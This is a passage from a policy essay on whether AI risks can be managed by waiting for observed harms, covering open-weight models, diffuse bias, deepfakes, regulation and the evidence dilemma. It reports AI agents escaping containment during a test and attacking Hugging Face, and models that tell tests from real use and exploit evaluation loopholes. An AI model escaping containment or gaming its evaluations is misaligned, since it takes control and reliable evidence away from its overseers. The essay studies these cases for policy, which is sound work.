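In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind recommends an "observe and mitigate" strategy for many risks, in which a developer releases a technology in stages, watches for problems and tightens its safeguards in response. The company rejects this strategy for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. It gives the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule this out by calculation because, if it had happened, nobody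 would have survived to learn from it.

If an AI model helped someone create a pathogen and start a pandemic, investigators might work out exactly what had happened and governments might pass good laws, but millions of people could already be dead.

The same document contains the strongest argument for postponing some safety work. Google DeepMind expects AI capabilities to improve without large sudden jumps, as long as computing power and research effort also grow steadily. Developers should then see most dangers approaching, and can postpone work on those that no foreseeable model could cause. Postponing also helps because safeguards designed too early may turn out to be unnecessary or unusable.

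Harm can increase suddenly even when capability improves gradually. If making a pathogen takes ten difficult steps, a model that helps with nine may cause no outbreak, while a slightly better model that helps with all ten may cause the first. There would be no incidents on record before then. Gradual progress is therefore a reason to measure what models can do, but not much of a reason to wait for incidents.

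### Slow harms spread over many people

Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make hostile statements about groups of people. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out that such models still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different groups, and that researchers tend to neglect effects that are hard to measure.

If a bias of this kind in hiring software lowered one group's chance of getting an interview from 10 to 9 per cent, 10,000 of every million applicants from that group would lose an interview because of it. Another 900,000 would be rejected even without the bias, so only about one in 91 rejected applicants would have been harmed. None of them could tell whether the bias had affected them, so there would be no identifiable event for anyone to report.

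Researchers can still measure such a harm, which is the best reply to the claim that the feedback loop cannot deal with it. If they compared 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, they might find that 100 in one group and 90 in the other got interviews, a gap that often arises by chance. If the same rates held for 100,000 applicants from each group, the gap would be very unlikely to be chance. American regulators already rely on studies of whole populations when they set limits on fine particles in the air.

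Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends that governments fund research on risks and monitor how people use AI, instead of relying only on incident databases. This monitoring has to start early. Once nearly every employer uses similar hiring software, researchers have few unaffected applicants to compare with. They need data from before the software spread, so someone has to fund the data collection before there is evidence of harm.

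### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose weights anyone can download. People were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). By contrast, when the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, the company disabled them for every customer within hours, Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports.

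The developer of an open-weight model also cannot monitor how people use it, trace misuse to a source, or make anyone install a fix (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

Tools for making deepfakes are widespread, and the people who create them have strong reasons not to report what they do. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for creating images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96 per cent of the variants targeted women. Making a variant could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a home computer.

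People other than the developer can still notice the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, recorded 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, it notes that open-source video models became much more widely available that year, but also that its totals depend on where its analysts look. Businesses that use open-weight models can report problems too, which is why Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. If the pharmacy had run its chatbot on a downloaded model, it would still have had its logs even though the developer would have seen nothing.

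Openness also has safety benefits, because outside researchers can examine a model directly and find flaws its developer missed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. It also estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an incident involving a closed model can give several months' warning about open ones.

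These responses address how to notice harm, but not how to recall the model. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but they can't delete the copies on people's own computers. The most useful changes therefore have to come before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as safeguards added later. Results vary, though, and one attempt to apply such filtering to gpt-oss did not work.

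Tse and colleagues argue that open releases need more cautious danger thresholds than closed ones. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation, because prevention alone will not be enough.

### Capabilities that outpace the rules

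Even a fast law, such as the EU's ban on nudifying apps, takes longer than AI developers usually take to replace their models. Google DeepMind thinks it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research, including the development of their successors. New capabilities could then arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed starting with transparency laws, which would give legislators evidence for stricter rules later. In *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, the news site Transformer objects that he also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years. Legislators might still be studying the first company disclosures when it arrives.

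Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reply that AI changes society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it, and that they adapt much more slowly than the models improve. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research by itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents had produced. But even if AI can't write a good paper alone, it could speed up research that people direct.

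Slow adoption gives companies and regulators more time to learn from and respond to harms that depend on adoption, such as biased hiring. It gives little protection against an agent that escapes during a test, which can cause harm without any customer adopting it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Can near misses and tests stand in for harm?

If near misses and test results reveal a danger in time, people can act before a disaster happens. These warnings are most useful when they have the same causes as the disaster, as did the near miss six weeks before the 1974 crash near Dulles airport.

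Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the July attack a "clear warning shot" and expect more serious incidents to follow. That expectation is reasonable for other escapes, because impossible tasks, weak containment and alerts that staff did not act on could all recur with a more capable agent or a more important target, such as a hospital network. The attack is much weaker evidence about whether a terrorist could use a chatbot to make a pathogen, because that would not require any of those failures.

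Counts of minor incidents can even be falsely reassuring. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel chaired by James Baker later found that BP had mistaken declining injury rates for evidence that its refining processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so preventing them did little to prevent an explosion. Similarly, a drop in offensive chatbot replies would not show that AI agents had become easier to contain.

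Some disasters may have no visible near misses. Someone who tries and fails to make a pathogen at home with a downloaded model is unlikely to tell anyone. Tests of dangerous capabilities can help because they don't depend on a real attempt. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

A test that finds a dangerous capability is more informative than one that doesn't, because a model can fail a dangerous task even if it has the ability. It may have recognised the test, or the testers may not have found the right instructions. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained versions of it to be harmful and reported that they stayed below the company's "high" capability threshold. That was a sensible check, but people who download the model can try methods that OpenAI did not.

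### Forecasts or observed evidence?

Bengio and colleagues write that governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. California's policy report, by Bommasani and colleagues, quotes an earlier edition of Bengio and colleagues' report, which warned that waiting could "make mitigation impossible".

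Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue for acting before the evidence is conclusive, because the evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and the technology industry pays for much of the research. Tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. That history doesn't show that everyone who asks for more evidence is acting in bad faith. Most of Casper and his colleagues' proposals are ways for governments to get more information.

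The Internet Watch Foundation makes a similar argument, based on harm that has already happened. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, it says that "we cannot afford to wait until harms have already escalated before acting". It supports British legislation that would let designated bodies, including itself, test AI models for this danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, as with car accidents, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophes have neither, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they say that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also warn that confining powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

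Forecasts can also direct attention to the wrong risks. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that safety work should start from harms that people have suffered and trace them back to their causes. Developers had built filters to block forbidden content, but did not anticipate the very long conversations in which a chatbot's safety training became less effective.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about probability weakens Google DeepMind's comparison with the Manhattan Project, because physicists had equations for a nuclear reaction, whereas nobody can calculate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic. The risk could still be large without a reliable estimate, and a developer still has to decide whether to publish model weights, which it cannot recall afterwards.

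The two camps have more in common than their slogans suggest. Casper and Bommasani helped write the 2026 paper on open-weight models, and Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early-warning systems. The camps mainly disagree about burdensome restrictions before harm occurs, such as a ban on publishing a powerful model's weights.

Instead of such bans, Kapoor and colleagues want governments to focus on resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. This would also require acting on limited evidence, since Bengio and colleagues found little research on whether most resilience measures work against AI risks. Some of these measures would be worth having anyway. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to obtain a pathogen with or without a chatbot's help, and a hospital with offline backups can recover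 from a cyberattack by a person or an AI agent.
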